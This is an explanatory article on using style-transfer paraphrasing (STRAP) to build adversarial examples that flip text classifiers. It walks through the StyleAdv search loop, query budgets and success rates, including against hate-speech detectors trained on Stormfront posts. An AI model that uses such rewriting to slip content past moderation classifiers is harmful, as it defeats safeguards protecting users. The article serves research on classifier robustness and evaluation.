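# Text style transfer as a source of adversarial examples for classifiers

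## What are text style transfer and adversarial examples?

Text style transfer is the automatic rewriting of a text in another style while trying to keep its content. A style transfer system might turn a tweet into something like biblical English, or a casual e-mail into a formal one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it as before. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a style transfer system to rewrite sentences until a classifier changed its answer. They say they were the first to bring the two subjects together.

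A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a class, or label, from a fixed set. Spam filters and hate-speech detectors are text classifiers. Much of the research uses film reviews, with the labels "positive" and "negative". Competent readers would call the sentence "This is an infuriating film." negative, so that is its true label, and a working classifier outputs "negative" too. In the illustration that opens the paper by Qi and colleagues, a system set to biblical style rewrites the sentence as "How dreadful this movie is", which is only faintly biblical. The classifier's output changes to "positive", although readers would still call the sentence negative.

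### Two conditions, and who can check them

Write F for the victim classifier, meaning the model whose prediction the attack tries to change, x for the original text and y for its true label. The attacker starts from a text that the classifier gets right, so F(x) = y, and looks for an altered text x′ that meets two conditions:

1. the true label of x′ is still y;
2. the victim classifier no longer outputs y, so F(x′) ≠ y.

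The definition also applies to large language models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks models that receive only an instruction and a text and reply with the class in words. It counts a changed sentence as adversarial if the sentence keeps its meaning and the model misclassifies it.

Checking that F(x′) ≠ y takes one call to the classifier, but checking the true label is much harder, a difficulty specific to text. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of adversarial examples to image recognition, where the standard example is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after a little invisible noise is added. The altered picture still shows a panda because it looks the same. A sentence, however, can look nearly the same and have the opposite label, because adding "not" is enough to reverse it. Xu and colleagues point out that attacking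 a sentiment classifier would be trivial if the true label didn't have to be preserved, since replacing "amazing" with "awful" changes the prediction, as it should. They conclude that whether the original label survives is "inherently a human decision".

Software can estimate that decision. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares a language model's labels with human labels on 7,838 texts from a hate-speech benchmark, and the two differ on 1,066 of them, or 13.6%. The model is about as accurate as the best dedicated detectors, which is good enough for labeling in bulk but not for certifying the label of a particular sentence. Its accuracy may be lower on adversarial text, since a search for sentences that mislead one model may well find sentences that mislead another.

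Human readers also mislabel some reviews. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews that were either unaltered or had words replaced by one of nine automatic attacks. Participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the unaltered reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones. Because they made mistakes even on unaltered reviews, the effect of the attacks is the difference between the two figures, about 17 points. The effect varied widely by attack. Readers agreed with the original label only 55.4% of the time for two of the attacks, which is close to chance, and 87.5% of the time for another.

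A flip is a change in the classifier's prediction after rewriting, whether or not the true label also changed. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds a flip. The validity rate is the share of claimed adversarial examples that human raters say kept the true label. Suppose an attack on 100 reviews finds flips for 80 of them, and raters say 60 of those 80 rewrites kept the true label. The attack success rate is 80%, the validity rate is 75%, and the attacker has real adversarial examples for 60 reviews.

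An attack's success rate should be calculated only over inputs that the classifier originally got right. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) state this rule explicitly in *OASIS*. Without it, errors the classifier was already making would count as successes for the attacker.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on lax standards for preserving meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) took a well-known attack that swaps words for synonyms, asked people how similar the altered texts had to be to preserve the meaning, and raised the attack's similarity thresholds accordingly. After they also added a grammar check, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

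### From single characters to whole sentences

Researchers usually sort attacks by the unit of text they change. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) defines character-level attacks as those that insert, swap or remove characters, word-level attacks as those that do the same with words, and sentence-level attacks as those that rewrite the sentence directly. Attacks that use style transfer are sentence-level.

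*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks of every level on language models scoring scientific papers, and measures how much text each attack changed. The modification rate is the number of changed characters divided by the average length of the old and new sentences, computed only over sentences that differ. It can exceed 100% because a thorough rewrite may delete most of the old sentence and insert most of the new one. The similarity column gives BERTScore, an automatic estimate of how close two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1.

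| Level | Attack | Example of a change | Modification rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | DeepWordBug | "conjunction" → "conjufraction" | 0.9% | 0.98 |
| Character | PuncAttack | "conjunction" → "c&onjunction" | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| Word | TextFooler | "model" → "paragon" | 7.6% | 0.99 |
| Word | BERT-Attack | "implicit" → "explicit" | 13.6% | 0.98 |
| Sentence | StyleAdv (the attack of Qi and colleagues) | whole sentence rewritten in biblical style | 131% | 0.86 |

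BERT-Attack has an average similarity score of 0.98, but in the sample sentence it replaces a word with its opposite.

For typos and single-word changes, a natural definition of an adversarial example uses a small edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) gives the general form G(x, x′) ≤ ε, where G is a stand-in measure of distance and ε is the largest change that should pass unnoticed. Chen and colleagues compare the words at each position, allow at most 10% to differ, and require an automatic similarity score of at least 0.9.

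A limit of this kind cannot work for rewritten sentences. In the film review example, "How dreadful this movie is" differs from "This is an infuriating film" in all five word positions, a change of 100%, but gives the same verdict. "This is an enchanting film" differs in only one position, a change of 20%, and reverses the verdict. A limit loose enough to allow the restyled review would allow any five-word sentence, and one strict enough to exclude the reversal would exclude every serious change of style. Morris and colleagues accordingly list paraphrasing as the only one of the four families of attacks they review that is not expected to respect an edit-distance limit.

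They also observe that any change to a text is visible. Small edits can still produce convincing adversarial examples. In the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" was enough to reverse the prediction of BERT, a widely used language model that the experimenters had trained to classify sentiment. The example is convincing because a reader can see that the advice is the same. A reader has to make the same check on a biblical paraphrase, but with much more text to compare.

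### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and parameters, and can calculate which change to the input would do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and works by submitting texts and observing the classifier's output. Some classifiers return a confidence score with each label, so the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. Others return only the label, which Xu and colleagues regard as the more realistic setting. The attack by Qi and colleagues is black-box because it needs only the victim classifier's output.

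Each submission to the victim classifier is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make for one input. Chen and colleagues allow 1,000 queries in their main experiments and try smaller budgets from 100 upwards. Qi and colleagues stop at 50, arguing that a real attacker could not query a system too often. Some automatic attacks need thousands of queries, but people can manage with far fewer. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers altered film reviews by hand, under strict rules about preserving meaning, and changed the classifier's prediction in about half the cases after an average of 10.9 queries.

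An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the attack's query budget. With more queries, an attack can try more rewrites and is more likely to find one that changes the classifier's prediction. That rewrite is also more likely to have lost its original true label, because the search stops when the prediction changes, without a human reader checking the label.

### Style transfer and attribute transfer

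The attack relies on a definition of style from *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020). In that paper, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer follow Hovy (1987) and DiMarco and Hirst (1993) in "loosely" defining style as patterns of word choice and sentence structure among quasi-paraphrases, which are sentences with approximately the same meaning. They acknowledge that not all linguists accept a separation of style from meaning. A register is the style of a setting or genre, such as scripture or tweets. The paper's test material includes Shakespeare's plays alongside modernised versions, where "thou" corresponds to "you", and formal sentences alongside informal ones, where "you" may appear as "u".

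Under this definition, the output of a style transfer system must be a paraphrase of its input, whereas attribute transfer changes a property of the content. For example, rewriting "This is an infuriating film" as "How dreadful this movie is" is style transfer, while rewriting it as "This is an enchanting film" is attribute transfer, because the opinion changes and the style hardly does.

Research papers had often treated changing a text's style and changing its meaning as the same task, and systems built for style transfer did not reliably preserve meaning. When Krishna and colleagues had people rate the output of two leading systems meant to change only formality, the raters accepted fewer than 25% of the sentences as paraphrases of the originals. This was part of their motive for building STRAP, the paraphrasing system later used in the attack. An attacker needs the meaning preserved because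 if the rewriting has turned a bad review into a good one, a classifier that switches from "negative" to "positive" is correct.

In a longer example from Qi and colleagues, the original review recommends a film as an eye-opener for anyone unfamiliar with Pentecostal practices and with the theatrical phenomenon of "hell houses". The system rewrote the review in the styles of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. The classifier output "negative" for the tweet version, which begins "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea", but still output "positive" for the other four.

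The researchers say this rewrite keeps the meaning of the original, which is nearly right. It changes "hell houses" to "hell", which shifts the subject of the film somewhat. But the recommendation is unchanged, and the true label for a sentiment classifier depends only on that. If the task had been to sort films by subject, the change might have mattered.

### Why style looked useful to an attacker

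Qi and colleagues describe an adversarial attack as changing features of a text that are irrelevant to the classifier's task while leaving the relevant ones alone. Style is such a feature for most classification tasks, because those tasks concern meaning and style is by definition independent of meaning. Changing a text's style should therefore not change its true label, and any flip in the classifier's prediction is an error.

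If this is right, the attacker can meet Condition 1 almost automatically, without consulting a reader, and has many rewrites to choose from that look nothing like the original. A word-level attacker has to be wary of every substitution, because near-synonyms can express different judgments. Xu and colleagues give the example of replacing "good" with "tolerable", which a system that changed only style would never do.

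But the argument assumes that the system changes only style and that the correct label doesn't depend on style. Either assumption can be wrong. The formality systems changed more than style in most of the sentences that raters examined. Even a perfect system can change the correct label if the task depends on style. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but changes its correct label. The dependence on style is obvious in that task, but it is less obvious how much the correct label depends on wording for sentiment, hate speech or news, so the assumptions need testing against readers' judgements for each task.

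## How does a system rewrite a sentence in another style?

STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing), the system behind the first attack, rewrites a sentence in two steps. A paraphraser first puts the sentence into plain wording, which removes much of its style, and a second model then rewrites the plain version in the target style. Its best outputs are quite good. For example, STRAP rewrote the tweet "boredom gonna be the death of me one day" in the style of early 19th-century prose as "I shall die, one day, of the insupportable want of amusement."

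A translation system can learn from pairs of sentences that have the same meaning in two languages. Few such pairs exist for styles such as tweets and Bible verses, so Krishna and colleagues created their own. They used a paraphrasing model to turn real sentences in a given style into plain versions, then trained a second model to turn each plain version back into the original.

### Removing a style and putting it back

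Write P for the paraphraser and Xᵢ for a collection of real sentences in style i, such as verses of the Bible. For each sentence x in Xᵢ, the paraphraser produces a plain version z = P(x). A model Rᵢ then learns to recover x from z by minimising

loss = Σ L(x, Rᵢ(z)), summed over all x in Xᵢ,

where L is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives lower probability to the words of the original sentence. Most of the content is already in z, so what remains to learn is mainly the style, for instance that a plain "you" probably stood for "thou".

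To rewrite a new sentence s in style j, the system applies the paraphraser and then the model for that style:

s′ = Rⱼ(P(s)).

All styles share the same paraphraser, but each style has its own R. All these models started as copies of GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters.

The method only works if the paraphraser changes sentences thoroughly. If it left a Bible verse nearly as it was, Rᵢ could recover the verse by copying its input and would learn nothing about biblical style. Krishna and colleagues therefore trained the paraphraser on pairs with the same meaning and very different wording. Their raw material was a collection of over 50 million back-translated pairs. Each pair consists of an English sentence and a machine translation, into English, of the same sentence in Czech. Six filters cut the collection down:

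| Filter | Rule | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.41 million |
| Meaning | drop pairs with a low similarity score (the paper gives the cut-off as both 0.5 and 0.7) | 30.49 million |
| Three-word sequences | drop pairs with too many in common (over 50% or over 70%; again the paper gives both) | 9.03 million |
| Single words | drop pairs with more than 50% in common | 1.96 million |
| Word order | keep pairs whose shared words are at least 50% reordered | 112,010 |
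| Length | drop pairs that differ by more than five words, and very short or long sentences | 82,640 |
| Language | drop pairs that a language detector classes as not English | 74,550 |

About one pair in 690 survives. The word-order filter alone removes 94% of the pairs that reach it.

To test whether the paraphraser removed style, the researchers trained a classifier to tell eleven styles apart. It was right on 88.9% of real sentences but only 42.5% of their paraphrases. When the paraphraser was trained without the filters for different wording, the classifier was right on 51.5% of the paraphrases. A classifier retrained on paraphrases reached 65.8%, compared with about 9% for random guessing, so some style remained. The model for biblical style therefore learns from paraphrases that keep traces of biblical style, but in use it receives paraphrases with traces of other styles. That mismatch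 may be one reason why STRAP often misses its target style.

### Scoring a rewrite

Krishna and colleagues scored each output in three ways. Style accuracy (ACC) is 1 if a classifier assigns the output to the target style and 0 if it doesn't. Similarity (SIM) comes from a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers and measures how close two lists are. Fluency (FL) is 1 if another classifier, trained on people's judgements of grammaticality, accepts the sentence.

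Each score is easy to satisfy alone. A system that answered every input with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" would do very well on Shakespearean style and fluency, and one that returned its input unchanged would do very well on similarity. Some earlier papers averaged each score over a whole test set and then combined the averages, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system copies one sentence and answers another with a random line of Shakespeare. The copy scores 0 for style and 1 for similarity, the random line scores 1 for style and 0 for similarity, and both score 1 for fluency. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and their geometric mean is 0.63, which is fairly high given that the system restyled neither sentence. If the three scores are multiplied for each sentence before averaging, both sentences get 0.

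The combined score that the researchers propose does this:

J = (1/N) Σ ACC(x) · SIM(x) · FL(x), summed over the N test sentences.

They also built the cheating system. On a collection of informal and formal sentences, it copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. The table compares it with STRAP and two earlier style transfer systems, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

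| System | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of averages | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or retrieve | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT (2019) | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM (2020) | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |

The cheating system scores marginally better than both earlier systems by the geometric mean, but far worse by J. Only three of the 23 earlier papers that the researchers surveyed combined absolute scores sentence by sentence. *RT-SFT* (2026) reports that returning the input unchanged still earns a high BLEU score, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text, even though style accuracy is near zero.

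J is only as reliable as the similarity score it includes. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) built 500 test samples to test what such scores measure. For each source sentence, they made one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed close to the original wording but contained a deliberate error. For example, one source headline says the president of China had lunch with the Brazilian president, and the faulty rewrite replaces the Brazilian president with the first lady. Human raters then scored how well each rewrite preserved the content. BERTScore, the similarity measure in the earlier table of attacks, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the raters' scores, and a comparison of sentence vectors had 0.01. Llama 3 70B, a large language model, reached 0.82 when its prompt named the intended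 style and asked for a content rating.

The test set was designed to be difficult for similarity metrics. On the output of ordinary style transfer systems, BERTScore's average correlation with human ratings was 0.69. Still, the similarity model used for STRAP also compares sentences without information about the intended style, so it probably has the same weakness and can score a faithful but thorough rewrite too low and a rewrite with a small but serious error too high.

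### What each part contributes

Krishna and colleagues removed parts of STRAP one at a time. When they skipped the paraphraser at inference and gave the restyling model the original sentence, style accuracy fell from 67.7% to 27.5% on the formality data and from 71.7% to 40.1% on Shakespeare. Similarity rose because the outputs stayed closer to the inputs. Training the paraphraser without the filters that select for different wording had a similar effect on Shakespeare, where style accuracy fell to 49.7%, similarity rose from 56.4 to 64.4, and the researchers found more copying in the outputs.

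Replacing GPT-2 with smaller networks that had no prior training on general text raised style accuracy on the formality data to 84.6% but lowered similarity in meaning from 72.5 to 43.8. A single restyling model shared between styles did nearly as well as separate models for formality but much worse for Shakespeare.

The user can adjust the trade-off between style and content without retraining the model. When STRAP writes a sentence, it can take the most likely word each time, or draw at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen value p. A higher p gives more varied and more strongly styled sentences that keep less of the content. Random drawing can also give a different rewrite of the same input on each run, which helps an attacker who wants many candidates.

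### Eleven styles

Formality and Shakespeare transfer each involve only two styles. For a harder test, Krishna and colleagues collected nearly 15 million sentences in eleven styles: Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, James Joyce, song lyrics, tweets, tweets in African American English, transcripts of conversation, and prose from three periods between 1810 and 2010. The collection has 5.2 million tweets but only about 27,500 sentences of Shakespeare. They took 1,000 sentences from each style and rewrote them in each of the other ten, for a total of 110,000 rewrites.

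With p at 0.6, the style classifier labelled fewer than half of the outputs (48.4%) as the target style. Average similarity was 63.5, 71.1% of outputs counted as fluent, and J was 20.7. The table gives the figures for the five styles in the last section's example attack, with the same classifiers' results on real sentences for comparison.

| Target style | Outputs recognised as target | Similarity | Fluent outputs | Real sentences recognised | Fluent real sentences |
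|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 52.5% | 55.1 | 79.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% |
| Romantic poetry | 62.4% | 60.3 | 51.8% | 93.8% | 40.2% |
| Shakespeare | 52.1% | 58.6 | 65.4% | 86.1% | 59.9% |
| Lyrics | 53.4% | 68.6 | 71.4% | 88.7% | 78.9% |
| Tweets | 28.9% | 67.5 | 72.2% | 80.7% | 79.9% |
| All eleven styles | 48.4% | 63.5 | 71.1% | 88.0% | 71.9% |

The low fluency scores are less worrying than they seem, because real romantic poetry also scores low. Only 40.2% of its lines count as fluent, a smaller share than for STRAP's imitations, so for this style the score mostly measures how far a line is from ordinary modern English.

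Low style accuracy is harder to dismiss, because the same classifier recognises the style of 88% of real sentences. Some of the misses are confusions between similar styles, such as lyrics that the classifier takes for poetry, or tweets that it assigns to the other collection of tweets. Others are presumably plain paraphrases with little style, such as "How dreadful this movie is", a film review that was meant to sound biblical.

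Whether a rewrite is actually in the target style affects what we can learn about classifiers from the attack. If a "biblical" rewrite changes the victim classifier's prediction, the cause may be the biblical style, or it may just be the paraphrasing. An attacker can ignore this distinction, because any rewrite that changes the prediction is useful to them, whatever its style.

### Where the content gets lost

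Krishna and colleagues print the intermediate paraphrase for four bad rewrites, so it is possible to see which pass caused the damage.

The first is a line of Shakespeare to be rewritten in biblical style, "Have you importuned him by any means?" To importune someone is to pester them. The paraphraser got the meaning wrong and produced "did you ever try to import him?" The biblical model then correctly changed the style but kept the error, giving "hast thou ever tried to import him?"

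In another case the input was "The machine itself is made of little straws of carbon." The paraphrase was "the machine is made of straw", and the tweet version was "Machine made of straw." The meaning again changed in the first pass, which dropped "carbon". Training the paraphraser on pairs that share few words may encourage this, since leaving a word out is one way to avoid repeating it.

The third error comes from the second pass. A speaker in a recorded conversation mentioned classes "out at uh Ray Hubbard". The paraphrase, "they're offering a course at Ray Hubbard's", is close enough. The Shakespeare model then wrote "They do offer a course at the house of the Dukedom." It had learned from plays full of dukes, and it replaced a presumably unfamiliar name with something typical of the style. The same kind of substitution probably affects film reviews. STRAP's Shakespearean version of "Movies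 are always funnier in the cinema" is "It always is more humorous in the theatre."

These three errors would matter little to a sentiment classifier, because none of the rewrites reverses an opinion, but the fourth error would matter. "Knoxville aint for me" became "I'm not in Knoxville" and then "i don't know Knoxville". The original means that the writer doesn't like Knoxville or doesn't suit it. Both later versions are still short negative sentences about the writer and Knoxville, but neither expresses that judgement. If an attack used this rewrite and the classifier's label flipped from "negative" to "positive", it would be hard to call the new label a mistake, because the rewritten sentence has no clear sentiment.

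Later work also suggests that rewriting through a plain version loses some of the meaning. *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that imitate individual authors, using an automatic score for whether the original and the rewrite each imply the other. STYLL and ASTRAPOP, which go through a neutral paraphrase, scored 0.68 and about 0.63. TinyStyler and AuthorMix, which work directly on the original sentence, scored 0.75 and 0.83. The systems differ in other ways too, so the paraphrase may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result fits with STRAP, where skipping the first pass also preserved more of the content but lost most of the style.

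### Prompting a language model instead

STRAP needs tens of thousands of sentences in a style and a separate training run before it can write in that style. *ParaGuide* (Horvitz, Patel and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate training run. It trains one model to reconstruct sentences from paraphrases, then steers the model towards a style during generation using an existing style classifier or a small sample of an author's writing.

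Prompting a large language model requires even less. The user names the style in the instruction and perhaps adds a few examples of it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which examines how language models alter people's writing, uses the instruction "Rewrite the following text in a more formal way without adding or removing content". The user can change the target style by changing a word or two. How well the model changes the style and preserves the content remains an open question.

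Whether a system has made a sentence formal depends on what counts as formal. To build their test set, Pauli and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite ungrammatical, slangy sentences formally. Human raters gave 99% of the formal samples an average style score of at least 3 out of 5. In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, by which formal English hedges, prefers nouns to verbs and avoids direct address, while a sentence that is merely free of slang and errors is casual. They had GPT-4o apply this definition to 1,000 "formal" sentences from GYAFC, the standard collection for this task, and only 98 passed. Krishna and colleagues also used GYAFC to test STRAP on formality, so STRAP's style accuracy there measures how well its output resembles sentences that are mostly just free of slang and errors.

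The choice of training examples can make a large difference. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, was trained on GYAFC and scored an F1 (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.06 out of 1 at turning informal sentences into strictly formal ones. Yu and colleagues also built their own training set by having GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,500 casual GYAFC sentences both formally and informally, with people revising the results. After training on these 4,500 sentences, GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.88. Putting examples in the prompt did not produce the same gain.

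Strict formality also makes the content more likely to change. Informal sentences often leave things out, as in "unless it's with the wrong man", and a formal version has to supply them. Feeling can also be lost. In the researchers' illustration of the three levels, "sooo weird" in the informal version becomes "an unexpected event occurred" in the formal one. This is a fair paraphrase, but "unexpected" is milder than "weird", and a similar change to a lukewarm film review could leave readers unsure whether it was negative.

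Thillainathan and colleagues used human raters to test how well GPT-5.1 imitates literary styles. They gave the model sixteen passages by an author from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly older books, and asked it to rewrite another author's sentences in that style. Three raters judged each rewrite of 50 sentences. The model averaged 1.51 out of 2 for preserving meaning, statistically indistinguishable from the best system in the comparison. It scored 0.40 for style, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

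A score like this can allow rewrites that add details missing from the source. GPT-5.1 rewrote "'I want to tell you something,' I said: 'I want to tell you all'" so that the speaker breaks in "at last" and offers to "lay it bare" before everyone. The rewrite sounds like an old novel and roughly keeps the meaning, but GPT-5.1 invented the interruption and the long wait before it.

*HyperStyler* (2026) reports much the same pattern for GPT-5.4. Annotators who compared each original with its rewrite chose the rewrite as closer to the target author's style only 47% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 1.17 for preserving meaning, close to the top score of 1.20, which ParaGuide achieved. ParaGuide's rewrites were chosen even less often, 44% of the time. A system that changes little can more easily score well on meaning, as the copying baseline showed. In *RT-SFT*, a smaller model with five examples in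 its prompt also stayed too close to its input when rewriting toxic sentences politely. Further training improved style accuracy in all four domains tested, including Shakespeare and formality.

These results probably understate what prompting can do for an attacker. An individual novelist's style is hard to recognise, and raters in the *AuthorMix* study agreed about style only slightly better than chance. Biblical English is easier to produce and to spot because it has obvious markers such as "thou" and "cometh". The evidence on verse is less directly relevant. *Still Not There* (2025) covers converting Sanskrit epic poetry into prose, where a small model trained for the task clearly outperformed general language models, even after they had also received some training on it.

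A prompted model may also add a style that nobody requested. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared personal stories before and after rewriting by models from three providers. The rewrites had fewer first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of"), longer words, and a more varied vocabulary. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced these changes by about a third. If the same thing happens when the prompt asks for biblical English, the rewrite will differ from the original in both the requested style and the added one, and either could cause the classifier to change its label.

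## How does the attack find a rewrite that changes the prediction, and how often does it succeed?

The attack, which Qi and colleagues call StyleAdv, works by trial and error. STRAP rewrites a text in several styles, and the attacker submits each rewrite to the victim classifier. If none changes the prediction, STRAP produces more rewrites, and the attacker stops after 50 queries. The attack changed the prediction for 91% to 96% of the film reviews attacked, depending on the classifier, but for only 31% to 59% of the posts in a hate-speech collection.

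### The search

The attack starts from a text x that the victim classifier F correctly labels y, and goes as follows:

1. Use STRAP to rewrite x in five styles: Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics.
2. Submit the rewrites to F one by one, and keep every rewrite x′ for which F(x′) ≠ y.
3. If there is one such flip, return it. If there are several, return the one closest to x.
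4. If there are none, change the random seed and go back to step 1.
5. Record a failure if 50 queries pass without a flip.

A new random seed usually makes STRAP produce a different sentence in the same style. If each round uses one rewrite per style, 50 queries would last ten rounds, but the paper doesn't specify the number of rewrites per round.

StyleAdv uses only the classifier's label and starts every rewrite from the original text, keeping nothing from failed attempts. Its success therefore depends heavily on how many rewrites it can try. A word-level attacker who can see confidence scores may instead keep a replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence, then look for a second one to add.

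Step 3 compares sentences as lists of numbers, or vectors, much as STRAP's similarity score does. The vectors come from a family of models called Sentence-BERT. Write e(x) for the vector of x. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(e(x), e(x′)) = e(x) · e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖).

Among the rewrites that change the prediction, the attack returns the one most similar to the original, but it sets no minimum similarity. If only one of the 50 rewrites changes the prediction, the attack returns that rewrite, however little it resembles the original.

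Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, reran StyleAdv to compare it with their own attack. They couldn't tell from the StyleAdv paper or code which similarity model to use, and the original researchers told them that any would do. This is right for the success rate, because the attack compares only rewrites that have already changed the prediction. The choice matters more for the quality of the final sentence.

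Their version also generates all 50 rewrites, ten in each style, before classifying any of them. Given the same 50 rewrites, it succeeds on exactly the same texts as a search that stops at the first rewrite that changes the prediction. It uses more queries, but it may have several successful rewrites to choose from and so may return one closer to the original text.

### One review in five styles

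The film review about Pentecostal practices and "hell houses" shows a single pass through the five styles. The table compares the parts of the sentence that changed most.

| Version | Verdict on the film | Who it is for | "hell houses" becomes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "it's an eye-opener" | "anyone unfamiliar with" | (unchanged) | Positive |
| Shakespeare | "This is a great eye-opener" | "any that knows not of" | "hell" | Positive |
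| Tweets | "This eye-opener is for" | "anyone who has no idea about" | "hell" | Negative |
| Bible | "This is a great eye-opener" | "them that are unlearned in" | (missing) | Positive |
| Poetry | "Great eye-opener" | "those who know not of" | "hell" | Positive |
| Lyrics | "It's a great eye-opener" | "anyone who doesn't know about" | "hell" | Positive |

Four of STRAP's five rewrites call the film a "great" eye-opener, which strengthens the praise because the original doesn't contain the word "great". None of these four changed the classifier's prediction. Only the tweet version, which also leaves out "great", changed it.

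Besides the word "houses", the tweet version dropped the contrast between Pentecostal practices "in general" and hell houses "in particular", which hardly matters for sentiment. It also weakened the verdict. The original states that the film is an eye-opener, whereas the tweet version assumes this and states who the film is for. The tweet version is still a recommendation, but it contains less praise for a classifier that relies mainly on words of praise and blame, and "has no idea" probably appears more often in complaints than in compliments.

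If this explanation is right, the prediction change has little to do with tweet style. The rewrite contains no hashtag, slang or abbreviation, and would pass as an ordinary sentence in a review. An easy test would be to add "great" to the rewrite and submit it again, but the paper reports no such test.

The tweet style seems to be the least distinctive of the five. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from rewritten ones. BERT was right 78.4% of the time for the tweet style and between 92.6% and 94.7% of the time for each of the other four.

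### Texts, classifiers and rival attacks

Qi and colleagues tested the attack on three classification tasks. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and HS contains posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. AG's News contains news articles to be sorted by subject. The last three columns of the table give each victim classifier's accuracy before any attack.

| Dataset | Classes | Average length | Training texts | Test texts | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
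|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive, negative | 19.3 words | 6,920 | 1,821 | 91.71% | 88.08% | 90.06% |
| HS | Hateful, clean | 19.2 words | 7,074 | 1,999 | 92.35% | 90.55% | 92.50% |
| AG's News | World, sports, business, science and technology | 37.8 words | 128,000 | 7,600 | 91.23% | 90.99% | 91.28% |

(For AG's News, Kassem and Saad give 120,000 training texts.)

The attack targets three related language models, each trained further for the task. BERT has 110 million parameters. ALBERT has only 11 million because several layers share the same parameters, and DistilBERT is a 65-million-parameter model trained to imitate BERT. All three were released between 2018 and 2020 and are very small by current standards. STRAP, the rewriting system, makes two passes, each using a model with seven times as many parameters as BERT.

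The researchers compared StyleAdv with two older sentence-level attacks, also limited to 50 queries per text. SCPN (2018) paraphrases a sentence to fit a syntactic template, for example by moving a clause to the front. The other attack, which the paper calls GAN (2018), converts a sentence into a vector, alters the vector slightly and converts the result back into text. GAN stands for generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce convincing fakes by training against another that tries to detect them. The researchers couldn't get this attack to work on HS or AG's News, so they report its results only for SST-2.

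Comparing StyleAdv with either rival attack doesn't isolate the effect of style. The training data for SCPN and STRAP's paraphraser came from the same back-translated corpus, but SCPN uses an older and weaker kind of network. So if StyleAdv does better, the reason could be the styles or GPT-2's better paraphrasing. A fairer comparison would run only STRAP's first pass, which adds no style, with the same 50 queries.

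### The success rates

| Dataset | Attack | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | GAN | 26.42% | 39.40% | 47.53% |
| SST-2 | SCPN | 52.84% | 59.98% | 64.73% |
| SST-2 | StyleAdv | 91.47% | 95.51% | 96.21% |
| HS | SCPN | 6.56% | 7.56% | 1.36% |
| HS | StyleAdv | 51.25% | 59.03% | 31.00% |
| AG's News | SCPN | 32.98% | 30.91% | 51.04% |
| AG's News | StyleAdv | 58.36% | 80.70% | 89.54% |

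StyleAdv has the highest success rate in every comparison. According to the paper's abstract, success rates can exceed 90% "without much effort", but StyleAdv exceeds 90% only on film reviews. Its success rate averages 72.6% across all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and 47.1% on hate speech.

Which classifier is easiest to attack depends on the task. DistilBERT is the easiest on reviews and news but by far the hardest on hate speech, where the attack succeeds 31% of the time, little more than half its success rate against ALBERT. The paper doesn't explain why. It also doesn't break the results down by style, so we can't tell whether biblical rewrites, for example, account for most of the changed predictions.

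Qi and colleagues suggest that hate speech classifiers rely on abusive words, which a paraphrase can't easily replace, but they leave the matter for future work. If so, flipping a prediction in either direction would be difficult, because paraphrasing tends to keep the slurs in a hateful post and seldom adds one to a clean post.

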